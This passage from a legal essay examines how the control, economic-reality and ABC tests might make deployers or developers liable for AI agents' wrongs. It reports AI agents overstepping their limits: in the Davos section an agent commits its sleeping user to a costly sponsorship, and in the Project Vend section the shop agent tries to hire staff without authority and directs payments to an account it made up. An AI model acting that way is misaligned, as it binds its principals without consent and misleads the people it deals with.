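These courts accepted that a rule in an app can control a worker as well as a foreman can, and the same should apply to a rule in a system prompt. But the facts that most helped Uber have no counterpart in software. An AI agent does not choose which days it works, refuse a job because it pays badly, or sign up with a competitor. The same underlying model may be working for a rival property manager at that moment, but only because the developer sold it to both. If freedom to turn down work is what makes an Uber driver independent, an AI agent is less independent than the driver. The agent's freedom lies in choosing how to do an assigned task,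 which is the kind of freedom the control test was supposed to examine.

Amazon's arrangements are a closer match for AI agents, because Amazon usually gets its drivers through another company. Cunningham-Parmeter describes a 2016 Labor Department investigation into one such company, VHU Express. The drivers had contracts with VHU, but Amazon set their wages and fuel allowances and required them to clock in at its warehouse, collect their routes from a dispatcher and upload their scanner data at the end of the day. The department found that they were Amazon's employees for wage purposes. Like Amazon, a deployer that rents an AI agent from a developer may direct the work even though another company's name is on the contract.

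Accident victims have had mixed results against Amazon. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed one victim's claims in 2019, a year after the court in Los Angeles let Aaron Young's continue. Some recent juries have been more willing to find control. The ABA Journal reports that in 2023 a South Carolina jury found that Amazon controlled essential aspects of a contract driver's work and held it liable for $44.6 million after the driver injured a motorcyclist. CVN's *Bradfield et al v. Amazon Logistics et al* (2024) records a $16.2 million verdict in a Georgia trial over an injured child. The jury decided that Amazon had enough control to be liable for the driver's conduct, but it assigned only 10 percent of the fault to the driver and 85 percent to Amazon for negligent training. Most of the verdict therefore did not depend on the driver's status.

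By July 2026, Amazon Logistics had formally conceded agency liability in at least one case after first denying it, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026). In that case, a Massachusetts jury awarded $56 million to a 78-year-old man whom a delivery van had hit head-on. The concession sets no precedent for other cases.

Cunningham-Parmeter attributes the uneven results to judges asking whether a company had control without asking why control matters. In an accident case, control should help to identify a company that could have prevented the harm and can fairly bear the cost. The criticism is stronger for AI agents because so many of the usual facts about workers are missing. A court that kept this purpose in mind would give far more weight to whether the management firm could have kept the AI agent away from the boiler than to whether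 it chose the tone of the agent's emails.

### The English approach

English courts put less weight on control over how work is done. They ask whether the relationship was employment or "akin to employment". In a 2012 case about a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips observed that many employees do skilled work that nobody else in the organisation could direct. He said control now concerns what an employee does more than how he does it.

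In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations the bank arranged for job applicants and staff. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. He charged a fee for each report, could refuse work, had other patients and carried his own insurance. In *BXB* (2023), the same court found that an elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation was in a relationship akin to employment, based partly on his work for the organisation, its control over him and his place in its hierarchy. The claim still failed because the elder's crime was not closely enough connected with that role.

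Under this approach, an AI agent's freedom to choose its own steps would matter less. The management firm's AI agent does the firm's work for the firm's tenants and has no business of its own. If Parliament removed the requirement that the wrongdoer be a person, an English court could find the relationship akin to employment without first deciding how closely anyone had supervised the software. A developer with hundreds of customers and its own insurance looks much more like the doctor in *Barclays*.

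### The Davos sponsorship

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the American test to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed on Heyneman's behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

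Yao likens Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because Heyneman set the goal while the AI agent decided whom to approach, what to offer and which terms to accept. On this view, if the agent chooses means that are wrongful, financially binding or otherwise high-risk, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that let it make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts or payments.

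Yao would have courts apply the test by reading the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, messages, tool use and approvals, to see whether a chain of steps connected the user's goal with the harmful act. The sponsorship was unauthorised, but it was still a way of getting Heyneman into Davos, so Yao applies the control test. For an AI agent that drifts into pursuing a new goal, Yao uses the rules on employees who leave their work for their own purposes. The company most likely to be sued often keeps the log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or suspiciously thin.

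As reported, the incident was a contract dispute. Whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs would depend mainly on whether he had authorised the deal or led the businessman to believe he had. The control test does not resolve that question. To apply the test, suppose that the AI agent also carelessly and incorrectly told the businessman that Heyneman already had the money. The businessman turned away another sponsor as a result and now sues Heyneman for his loss. Suppose too that the court treats the false statement as a tort for which a human assistant would have been liable.

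On Yao's reading, Heyneman is not vicariously liable, because he directed none of the steps. If the AI agent is treated as a servant, as Lior treats it, he probably is liable, because he could have told it to promise nothing, asked it to check with him before agreeing to anything, or switched it off before going to bed. An employer still has the right to control an assistant while asleep. The facts of that night are the same on both readings, which differ only on whether to count the control Heyneman had or the control he used.

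Existing law favours counting the control a principal had, even if he did not use it. Yao cites the Restatement for the contractor rule but describes the test as depending on the degree of control the principal "exercises". Under section 7.07, a right to control is enough. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for federal juries last updated in July 2026, also defines a legal agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control". *Ayala* supports counting unused control even more firmly. If a hirer could escape liability by showing that he had left the worker alone, many employers of experienced staff would escape it too.

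Yao's result may still be right for some products. A right to control must include a practical way to use it, and a user has only the controls that the product offers. If Heyneman's AI agent had a spending limit that he left switched off, the case for treating him like an employer is fairly strong. If it had no such setting, he could only type instructions, with no way to enforce them, while the company that ran the agent could have blocked every financial commitment. A court could then find that the company, and largely not Heyneman, had the right to control the means that caused the loss. The court would reach Yao's conclusion without relying on the fact that Heyneman was asleep.

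A deployer would have more difficulty than Heyneman in arguing that the AI agent was a contractor. The management firm wrote the system prompt, connected the agent to the boiler and could have added an approval step for the whole building, so it would have difficulty claiming that it had only asked for a result.

Yao's comparison also leaves the victim without a contractor to sue. The law can usually excuse the hirer of a contractor because the victim can sue the contractor instead, but here the supposed contractor is a program. Yao substitutes the developer, comparing it to a company that gives a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. However, the control test does not make suppliers of tools liable. The businessman would have to prove that the product was defective or that the developer was careless, and Yao does argue that an AI agent able to make large commitments without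 confirmation is badly designed. If the court disagreed, nobody would compensate the businessman, whereas a human contractor would have been liable for his own false statement.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant in the management firm's position can no longer argue that it isn't liable because the AI agent acted by itself. Assembly Bill 316, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* dates to January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

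The legislature was mainly concerned with causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that a later, independent event was the real cause of the harm. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that the bill stops defendants from presenting an AI system's decision as such an event. The management firm could not admit that it was careless to connect the AI agent to the boiler and then argue that the agent's own choice broke the link between the firm's carelessness and the burst pipes. The analysis describes the bill as largely preemptive, since nobody had yet tested the defence in court. The nearest example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) was a foreign case in which Air Canada tried and failed to blame its chatbot.

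Under the statute, a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault (share of the blame) of other people or companies. The defendant can also raise any other affirmative defence, which is a reason for avoiding liability even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Earlier in 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature later added this list of defences.

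The text of AB 316 does not seem to impose the strict liability that TechNet also feared, because a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, as the Senate committee stressed. In the Assembly's own example, an autonomous car speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian, who must show that the company designed or tested its navigation software badly to win. AB 316 would remove one defence to the neighbour's claim, but he would still have to prove that the management firm had been negligent, or persuade the court to treat the AI agent as its employee.

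AB 316 does not mention employment, vicarious liability or the right to control, so a defendant can probably still argue that it did not control the means. When a company denies that a driver was its employee, it disputes something the victim must prove, and the Senate committee expected defendants to go on rebutting the plaintiff's case. The argument is safest when the defendant can show that someone else had the control. If Heyneman were sued in California and showed that his AI agent had no spending limit and that only the developer could have added one, he would be offering evidence of the developer's fault, which the statute expressly permits.

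Heyneman's defence would be weaker if he said only that he had set the goal and the AI agent had chosen the rest. The businessman could reply that this was the defence the statute forbids, restated in contractor terms. Heyneman could answer that the statute deals with what caused the harm, whereas he was disputing his legal relationship with the software. The statute's text does not settle which of them is right. Defendants who show that they had no right to control the harmful step avoid this problem because they need not mention the AI agent's autonomy, but those who rely on never having exercised control can hardly leave it out.

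## Applying the economic-reality test

Wage law uses the economic-reality test to separate dependent workers from those in business for themselves. For AI agents, this test gives much more consistent results than the control test does, but the result does not change with how much an agent may do without approval.

### The cases of the 1940s

In the 1930s Congress passed statutes on collective bargaining, social security and minimum wages that protected employees without usefully defining the term. The Supreme Court first faced this problem in *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), a collective-bargaining case, and refused to borrow the control test from tort law. As *United States v. Silk* (1947) recounts, *Hearst* rejected the "technical concepts pertinent to an employer's legal responsibility to third persons". The Court instead read "employee" in light of the problem Congress wanted to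 correct, which was workers' weak position in disputes over pay and hours. The economic-reality test therefore began as a deliberate departure from the tort rules that decide who pays when a worker injures a stranger.

*Silk*, a case about social security taxes, involved two groups of men who worked for a coal seller. One group unloaded coal from railroad cars and was paid by the ton. These men brought their own picks and shovels, came when they pleased and could work for others. The other group delivered the coal in trucks they owned, paid their own expenses and hired their own helpers. The Court held that the unloaders were employees and the truckers were contractors, although Silk left both groups largely free to come and go. The truckers had invested in small businesses and their profit depended on how well they ran them, while the unloaders could earn only through their labor. The Court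 named five considerations (control, opportunity for profit or loss, investment, permanence and skill) and added that none was decisive and the list was incomplete.

On the same day, the Court decided *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb*, about men who boned beef in a slaughterhouse. They worked under a contract, owned their tools and divided a joint payment among themselves. They were still employees under the Fair Labor Standards Act, because boning was one step in a continuous process and the slaughterhouse's acknowledged employees did the other steps. A week later, in *Bartels v. Birmingham*, the Court held that a dance hall's contractual right to control a bandleader did not make it his employer. It said that employees, in social legislation, are those "dependent upon the business to which they render service".

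Congress soon restored the common-law test for collective bargaining and social security but left the wage statute alone, according to the Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the proposal that preceded the current rule. The wage statute defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", which the Supreme Court has read as broader than the common law. It also defines an employee as an "individual" whom an employer employs. Software is not an individual, so a court could apply the economic-reality test to an AI agent only by analogy, as with the control test.

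### The Labor Department's 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule on how to apply the test. It largely restores a 2021 approach and replaces a 2024 rule that the department had stopped applying in May 2025. WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which summarises a law firm's analysis, gives the effective date as January 22, 2027. The firm's lawyers expect such rules to keep alternating as administrations change, so a legislature that wants a lasting rule for AI agents would be unwise to copy the current list of factors.

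The rule has five factors. The two "core" factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, carry more weight. If both indicate the same classification, the Department of Labor considers that classification substantially likely to be correct. The other three are skill, the permanence of the relationship, and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production, an idea that comes from *Rutherford*. The 2024 rule had no core factors. It also treated investment as a separate factor and considered how much the hirer had invested in its own business, which the new rule disregards.

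The new rule also treats the parties' actual practice as "more relevant than what may be contractually or theoretically possible". This is nearly the opposite of *Ayala*, which counted a hirer's right to control even if the hirer never used it. Sebastian Heyneman, who was asleep during the Davos negotiations, would therefore have a better argument about control under the new rule than under the *Restatement of Agency*, though control is only one of the rule's two core factors.

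Like the 2024 rule, the new rule does not change how workers are classified under other laws. Accident claims mostly fall under state tort law, so a judge hearing the neighbour's claim over the burst pipes would not have to consult the rule.

### An AI agent has no business of its own

The table applies the five factors to the management firm's AI agent, treating the firm as the possible employer.

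| Factor | What points towards a contractor | The management firm's AI agent | Does more autonomy change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (core) | The worker chooses the schedule, the projects and whether to work for others | It takes every request the firm sends it and cannot look for other work | Perhaps slightly, if the firm gives fewer instructions about method |
| Profit or loss (core) | The worker can gain or lose through initiative, investment or both | It has no earnings and no money to invest | No |
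| Skill | The worker brings specialised skill that the hirer did not provide | Its knowledge of boilers came from the developer | No |
| Permanence | The work is sporadic or has a fixed end date | The service runs until the firm cancels it | No |
| Integrated production | The work is separate from the hirer's production process | It works alongside the firm's staff in a single repairs service | No |

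The profit-or-loss factor matters most here. Under the rule, it favours employment when a worker cannot affect his earnings, or can do so only by working longer or faster. An AI agent cannot increase its earnings even in those ways. If it finds a plumber who charges half as much, the management firm keeps the saving. The skill factor favours contractor status because the firm did not teach the agent about heating, but the agent's knowledge of heating is the same with or without an approval step.

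Control is the only factor that autonomy could plausibly affect. If the management firm deleted every instruction about how to carry out repairs, the AI agent would have complete freedom over method. But the department's main examples of an independent worker's control are setting a schedule, selecting projects and working for others, and the software would still do none of these. A court might still decide that control had begun to favour contractor status. The two core factors would then conflict, and the court would have to return to the underlying question of whether the worker was in business for itself, which deleting the instructions would not have changed.

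An AI agent is arguably not economically dependent either, because it has no livelihood to lose. A courier, by contrast, may be unable to pay the rent if he loses his only customer. This argument fits the purpose of the test better than a count of the factors does, and it suggests that the test does not apply to software. Whether the agent always counts as an employee because it has no business or never does because it has no livelihood, its level of autonomy does not affect the result.

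If a court chose the first answer, the neighbour would benefit because the management firm could not claim that its AI agent was an independent business, and nobody would have to reconstruct the software's prompts and permissions to refute that claim. The firm would also gain nothing by removing an approval step to make the agent look more independent, whereas it might gain from doing so under the control test.

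The same feature makes the test useless to the firm's managers when they decide whether to let the AI agent control the boiler. The test classifies an AI agent that only drafts emails to plumbers the same way as one that can shut off the heating for the whole building. The managers would still have a financial reason to be careful, since the firm would be liable for the agent's wrongs, but the five factors would not help them decide which permissions were safe. A legislature that wanted firms to be liable could more simply make deployers liable for their AI agents' wrongs, instead of having judges work through five factors to reach the same conclusion every time.

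### Project Vend, an AI agent that ran a shop

The management firm's AI agent is easy to classify because nobody would mistake it for a business. An AI agent with its own stock, prices and budget is harder. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had one run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent was a version of the model Claude that they nicknamed Claudius. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was the "owner" of a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

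Claudius chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Anthropic reports that Claudius ran the shop badly at first. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. The shop lost money, and its value fell most sharply after Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

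Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better stock records and a second AI agent as chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20, or 17.7 percent of the $15,000 quarterly target. The business nevertheless expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. These models are now more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

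Anthropic does not say how it and Andon Labs shared the early losses, but Claudius cannot have borne any of them. It had instructions to keep its balance above zero, and bankruptcy might have ended its time as a shopkeeper, but it owned nothing that it could lose. When customers bought cubes cheaply, the loss fell on whoever had paid for the stock. Andon Labs also bought the laser-etching machine that later made some cubes profitable.

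Under the department's rule, initiative can satisfy the profit-or-loss factor without any investment, but only if it affects the worker's own profits. The best argument that Claudius was in business for itself is that it showed initiative. For example, when an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service. But a salaried shop manager may choose all the stock, set all the prices and determine whether the owner makes or loses money, and is still an employee because the money at risk is the owner's. Calling Claudius the "owner" did not make it one, just as the beef boners' contract did not make them contractors.

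The companies limited what Claudius could do. It had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. When it tried to recruit an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Without these limits, Claudius would have been much more autonomous, but the profits and losses would still have belonged to other people. A larger budget would have increased how much those people could lose without making Claudius any more of a business.

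A deployer could try to supply what Claudius lacked by forming a company, giving it $5,000 and letting an AI agent run it. The company could own stock, keep profits and go bankrupt, so on paper it would look much more like a contractor. But a seriously injured customer could recover little from it. The department's emphasis on actual practice would help a court here by letting it ask who put up the money and who could take the profits.

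Project Vend also shows that the test helps little in deciding which of two companies is liable. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. If a customer had lost money that way, the test would have ruled out blaming Claudius as a separate business, but it would not have settled whether the refund should come from Anthropic, which made the model and hosted the shop, or from Andon Labs, which built the shop's systems and stocked the fridge.

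### The developer usually looks like a contractor

A developer, unlike its software, can make profits and bear losses. Suppose the management firm's developer has several hundred other customers, pays for its own engineers and computers, and decides which work to accept. The management firm may insist on insurance, deadlines and quality standards, but the department treats such terms as neutral because businesses routinely demand them of each other. Both core factors therefore point towards a contractor. The open-ended subscription and the software's place in the repairs service point weakly towards employment, but are unlikely to outweigh the core factors.

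*Silk* also supports this result. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no sign that Congress meant to disturb the ordinary ways one business obtains another's services. For example, a contractor who builds a plant to a customer's specifications does not become the customer's employee. The answer could be different for a lone programmer who maintains the AI agent only for the management firm, during hours the firm sets and for hourly pay. If the programmer were also an employee under the control test, the firm would be vicariously liable for the programmer's careless update, without any need to compare software with a worker.

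The management firm could use the usual result as a defence. It would argue that it hired the developer to handle repairs and that the contractor rule applies, because the developer is an independent business under the government's test. The AI agent would then be part of the developer's equipment, like a roofer's ladder. If the court agreed, the neighbour would have to prove a claim against the developer or rely on the duties of care that a hirer still owes when it contracts work out.

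The neighbour's best reply is that the test exists to protect workers. Under it, the developer is a contractor because a company with its own capital and customers does not need a guaranteed minimum wage. That is a good reason to exclude the developer from a wage statute, but it is irrelevant to who should pay for the damage to the neighbour's floor.

The neighbour could find support in *Silk*, which also dealt with the drivers of Greyvan Lines, a furniture haulier. They owned their trucks but had to paint the company's name on them, carry goods only for Greyvan and obey its dispatchers. The Court held that they were contractors for social security purposes. Justice Wiley Rutledge, who would have sent the truckers' cases back to the lower courts, noted in a footnote that Greyvan might well be liable in tort to people its drivers injured. Albert Silk's company already paid for any damage its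 truckers caused, although they too were contractors under the statute. A company could therefore owe no employment taxes on its drivers and still have to pay for their accidents.

This reply also weakens the neighbour's own use of the test. The management firm can answer that if the test's protective purpose prevents the firm from relying on the developer's status, it also prevents the neighbour from arguing that the AI agent is an employee because it has no business of its own. Congress was trying to protect workers, and neither the neighbour nor the software is one. The court would then have to return to the control test or find another reason to hold the firm liable.

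The facts behind the economic-reality test can still help a court judge whether a developer could pay for the harm. A start-up with little capital that has built an AI agent for a single property manager may depend on that customer as heavily as NEA Delivery depended on Amazon, and excusing the property manager could leave the victim with nothing. When the developer is a large AI company, the property manager usually depends on the developer instead, because it could not build the service itself. A large developer could afford to pay for the burst pipes, but its wealth would not help the neighbour if the mistake was the property manager's decision to give the AI agent control of the whole building's heating.

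## Applying the ABC test

The ABC test presumes employment instead of weighing factors, and the hirer can rebut that presumption only by proving three separate things. California's courts have declined to apply the test in accident cases, but its simplicity might still appeal to a legislature that wanted a rule for AI agents.

### The three conditions

Dynamex, a courier company, treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when its managers concluded that contractors would be cheaper. From then on, the drivers had to supply their own vehicles and pay for fuel and insurance. Charles Lee, who had made deliveries for a total of 15 days, sued on behalf of the drivers and argued that the job itself had not changed. In the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the judges let the drivers' group claim proceed and adopted the ABC test for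 the state's wage orders, which are regulations on pay, hours and breaks. To show that a worker is a contractor, the hirer must prove that:

- (A) the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice;
- (B) the work falls outside the usual course of the hirer's business; and
- (C) the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

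If the hirer fails any one condition, the worker is an employee, so a judge who finds against the hirer on B need not consider A. The court suggested starting with B or C, which are often easier to decide than how much control the hirer had. It also criticized longer lists of factors because hirers and workers could rarely tell in advance how a judge would classify the worker, and because a hirer could adjust working conditions to suit the factors. The California Legislature later wrote the test into *Labor Code section 2775*, which applies it to the rest of the Labor Code and to unemployment insurance.

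The presumption determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3704. Existence of “Employee” Status Disputed* (2025), the injured person in a California accident case must prove that the worker was an employee. If the evidence leaves it unclear who had the right to control a driver, the company wins, whereas it would lose under the ABC test.

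### An airline's AI agent

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to answer passengers' messages. The airline tells it to settle problems quickly and within a budget, and the agent decides what to say, whom to rebook and how much to refund. A passenger with a severe allergy asks whether the crew will serve nuts on her flight. The agent says no without checking, and she becomes seriously ill on board. Section 2775 covers "a person providing labor or services for remuneration". Software is not a person and receives no pay, so a court could apply the ABC test, like the other tests, only by analogy.

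The airline's best chance is condition A, since nobody told the agent what to say about nuts. It might still fail, because the airline can rewrite the agent's instructions whenever it likes, and A requires freedom under the contract as well as in practice. The *Dynamex* opinion also describes a Vermont company whose knitters made children's clothes at home, on their own machines and at hours they chose. The company could not prove A, because it supplied the patterns. An airline's refund policy could work much like a pattern. A construction company in the same state did prove A for a specialist in restoring historic buildings, who set his own schedule, bought his own materials and had turned down a job with the company. An AI agent with a broad goal and its own budget is somewhat closer to the restorer, so this section assumes that the airline proves A.

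The airline would still have to prove part B, that the work is outside its usual business, but airlines answer passengers' questions every day. The airline might argue that its business is flying, but other courts have rejected similarly narrow descriptions. A resort that regularly advertised live entertainment could not claim that its performers worked outside its usual business, and a museum that held regular art classes could not claim this about their teacher.

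Condition C is even harder for the airline to meet. The hirer must show that the worker actually has an independent business, and permission to work for others is not enough. The developer may supply the same AI agent to ten airlines, but that is the developer's business, not the agent's. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* gives the example of a taxi company that could not prove C because a driver's city permit was valid only while he drove for that company. An AI agent whose passwords work only in one airline's booking system is at least as dependent on that airline as the driver was on the taxi company.

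The airline therefore loses on B and C whatever it proves about A. More autonomy can help a deployer only with A, so autonomy alone never frees it from liability under this test. Likewise, under *Dynamex*, a firm that lets its workers set their own hours and refuse jobs, perhaps to improve morale, may still have to treat them as employees. As under the economic-reality test, the airline would gain nothing by dropping a human check to make its AI agent look independent.

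The result is less impressive because condition C gives the same answer for every AI agent. No program has a trade of its own, so a court that applied the test to programs would always find employment and would never need A or B. The three conditions can distinguish between cases only when the test is applied to the company that supplies the AI agent.

### A dispatcher and a bookkeeper

Suppose one such supplier provides a delivery firm with an AI dispatcher, which assigns parcels to drivers and sets the order of their stops, and another provides a bakery with an AI bookkeeping service. Both are established companies with many customers, and each runs its software in its own way.

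| Condition the hirer must prove | The airline's AI agent | Supplier of the delivery firm's AI dispatcher | Supplier of the bakery's AI bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Freedom from control | Possibly, if the airline sets only goals | Probably | Probably |
| (B) Work outside the hirer's usual business | No | No, because dispatching is part of delivering | Yes |
| (C) Independent trade | No | Yes | Yes |
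| Result | Employee | Employee | Contractor |

Only part B of the test separates the two suppliers. Suppose the dispatcher's supplier installs a careless update that gives drivers impossible timetables, and a hurrying driver knocks down a cyclist. The delivery firm would be vicariously liable for the supplier's mistake. The bakery would not be vicariously liable if its bookkeeping supplier's update sent customers' bank details to a stranger. This distinction follows the court's examples in *Dynamex*, where decorators who regularly work on a bakery's cakes are part of its business, but a plumber who mends a leak in a shop's bathroom is not part of the shop's business.

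It is odd to call a software company with hundreds of customers an employee, and *Dynamex* was about individual workers. The Judicial Council of California also points out, in its jury instruction for Labor Code claims, that California's statute has many exceptions. One covers genuine contracts between businesses. The statute as it stands would probably not reach either supplier. A legislature that borrowed the ABC test for accidents without the exceptions would have to decide whether it wanted to treat such companies as employees. Using the test this way would also change the result in the burst-pipes case. The management firm's developer looked like a contractor under the economic-reality test, but under the ABC test the firm could not prove B, because arranging repairs is part of a property manager's usual business.

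The wording of B matters more for software than for people. In some states, including New Jersey, the hirer can satisfy B by showing that the work took place away from all its premises. California left this option out because many employees now work from home. An AI dispatcher runs in a data centre away from the delivery firm's premises, so under the New Jersey wording the firm might satisfy B just by showing where the servers are.

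### Does condition B track the risk of harm?

Applied to the dispatcher and the bookkeeper, B seems to identify the more dangerous service. A dispatcher's mistakes can hurt people on the road, whereas a bookkeeper's mostly lose money or expose private information. For other services, B can identify the safer one instead. Suppose the bakery hires a company whose AI agent controls the gas supply to its ovens overnight. A mistake could burn down the flats upstairs, yet the bakery could argue that gas safety is a specialist trade outside its usual business, like plumbing. An AI agent that designs birthday cakes works on the bakery's main product but is very unlikely to injure anyone.

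B is a better guide to what the hirer knows. A delivery firm can recognise an impossible timetable, while a baker may be poor at checking a ledger. The best reason for using B in an accident case is probably that its purpose carries over well from wage cases. The *Dynamex* court wanted rival firms whose workers do the same job to bear the same costs. A delivery firm that employs human dispatchers is liable for their carelessness, and a competitor should not avoid that liability by buying the service from a software company.

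The test's weakness is that a business can describe itself in more than one way. In the California Court of Appeal's *Josefina Alcazar v. IDEXX Laboratories, Inc* (2020), a courier carrying samples to a veterinary laboratory hit another car on a freeway. He worked for a separate courier company, but the laboratory designed the routes and could see when drivers reached each stop. Two judges held that driving was not part of the laboratory's business, which was testing. The third thought a jury could reasonably disagree, comparing the laboratory to a pizza parlour that both makes and delivers pizzas.

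The judges in *Alcazar* were considering one factor in the control test, but B would raise the same dispute. Some courts have looked past a company's own description of its business. Maine's highest court, for example, held that cutting timber was part of a timber company's usual business, although the company owned no harvesting equipment. A judge who followed that approach would reject the delivery firm's argument that it only drives vans and leaves the dispatching to others, while a judge who followed the majority in *Alcazar* might accept it. B is therefore less predictable than the table suggests, at least for services that support a firm's main product without being part of it.

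### Where the test applies

The injured motorists in *Alcazar* asked the court to use the ABC test, but it held that the common-law control test governs tort claims. It relied on *Garcia v. Border Transportation Group*, a 2018 decision described in CalChamber's *Independent Contractors’ ‘ABC Test’ Limited to Claims Arising Under a Wage Order* (2018). *Alcazar* is unpublished, so lawyers in California generally may not cite it as authority. But the state's jury instructions are consistent with it, explaining that respondeat superior, unlike wage law, involves no protective statute whose purpose could justify a broader test. A new draft in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) keeps this explanation and cites section 2775 only as a contrast. Courts in other states also do not appear to have used the ABC test to hold a hirer liable for a stranger's injuries.

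The court in *Alcazar* had a second reason for refusing, which could matter more for AI agents. California's appeal courts do not apply the ABC test to joint employment, where the question is whether a second company also employs the worker. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) reports that the federal Ninth Circuit takes the same view. A dispute between a deployer and a developer who both have power over an AI agent is much like a joint employment dispute, which the ABC test was not designed to settle.

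The ABC test is common in worker classification law. The American Constitution Society's *All California Companies Should Mind Their ABCs in Classifying Workers* (2018) counted 14 other jurisdictions that used it when California adopted it, though that count is now eight years old. Many states apply the test only to unemployment insurance, but the *Dynamex* court found that others, including Massachusetts, Delaware and New Jersey, used it more widely.

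California has since exempted some of the best-known workers from the test. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 22, which ride-hailing companies largely funded. Foley & Lardner's *California Supreme Court Upholds App-Based Driver Worker Classification Statute* explains that the measure exempts app-based drivers from the ABC test and makes them contractors if the company meets certain conditions, such as not dictating their hours. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). As a result, parcel drivers like those at Dynamex and drivers who deliver meals through an app may do similar work under different rules.

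It is disputed whether Proposition 22 also protects the companies from liability to people their drivers injure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Amici Curiae Brief* argues that voters made drivers contractors in every area of law, including tort. An opinion article in the Daily Journal replies that the measure regulates only relations between drivers and companies, not claims by injured third parties. The 2025 jury instruction noted that a different test applies to app-based drivers, but the 2026 draft omits this note. panish.law's *A Win for Accountability in Rideshare Litigation* (2025), written by a firm that represents accident victims, celebrated the removal and said that the control test still governs.

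In September 2026, an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of Emily Normandin-Parker, a 23-year-old who died on an Orange County freeway in 2023 after her Uber driver left her there. CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) reports the award and the arbitrator's rejection of Uber's arguments about Proposition 22. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator found Uber "vicariously liable" for the driver's negligence and did not accept that it was only a technology platform. Cunningham-Parmeter found the same platform argument in Uber's 2014 answer to the family of Sofia Liu, a six-year-old whom an Uber driver killed in a San Francisco crosswalk. An arbitrator's award is not a precedent, so the courts still have to settle the issue.

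A law on AI agents would invite similar campaigns, because the companies with the most AI agents would gain the most from an exemption. Its drafters should state whether any exemption also affects claims by injured people.

### The European presumption

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive also presumes employment, but only once facts indicate direction and control. The platform must then prove that the worker is not an employee. The directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. National law, collective agreements and practice define direction and control, taking into account the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

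A courier in Europe therefore has to produce some evidence of control before the presumption of employment applies, whereas in California it applies as soon as someone works for pay. The directive also has no equivalent of parts B and C of the ABC test. If a legislature copied the directive for AI agents, control would again be decisive, and the airline could argue that its highly autonomous agent had never triggered the presumption.

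Like the California statute, the directive is meant to protect workers, not the people they injure. It could still affect the delivery firm if the firm is a platform. An AI dispatcher that assigns jobs and tracks couriers may be evidence that the firm directs them, so buying the dispatcher might make the firm their employer.

### Should the law presume liability for AI agents?

A legislature could borrow only the ABC test's presumption from employment law. When an AI agent caused harm, courts would presume that the deployer was liable for the agent, as an employer is for an employee, and for the supplier's mistakes, unless the deployer proved facts like those in the ABC test.

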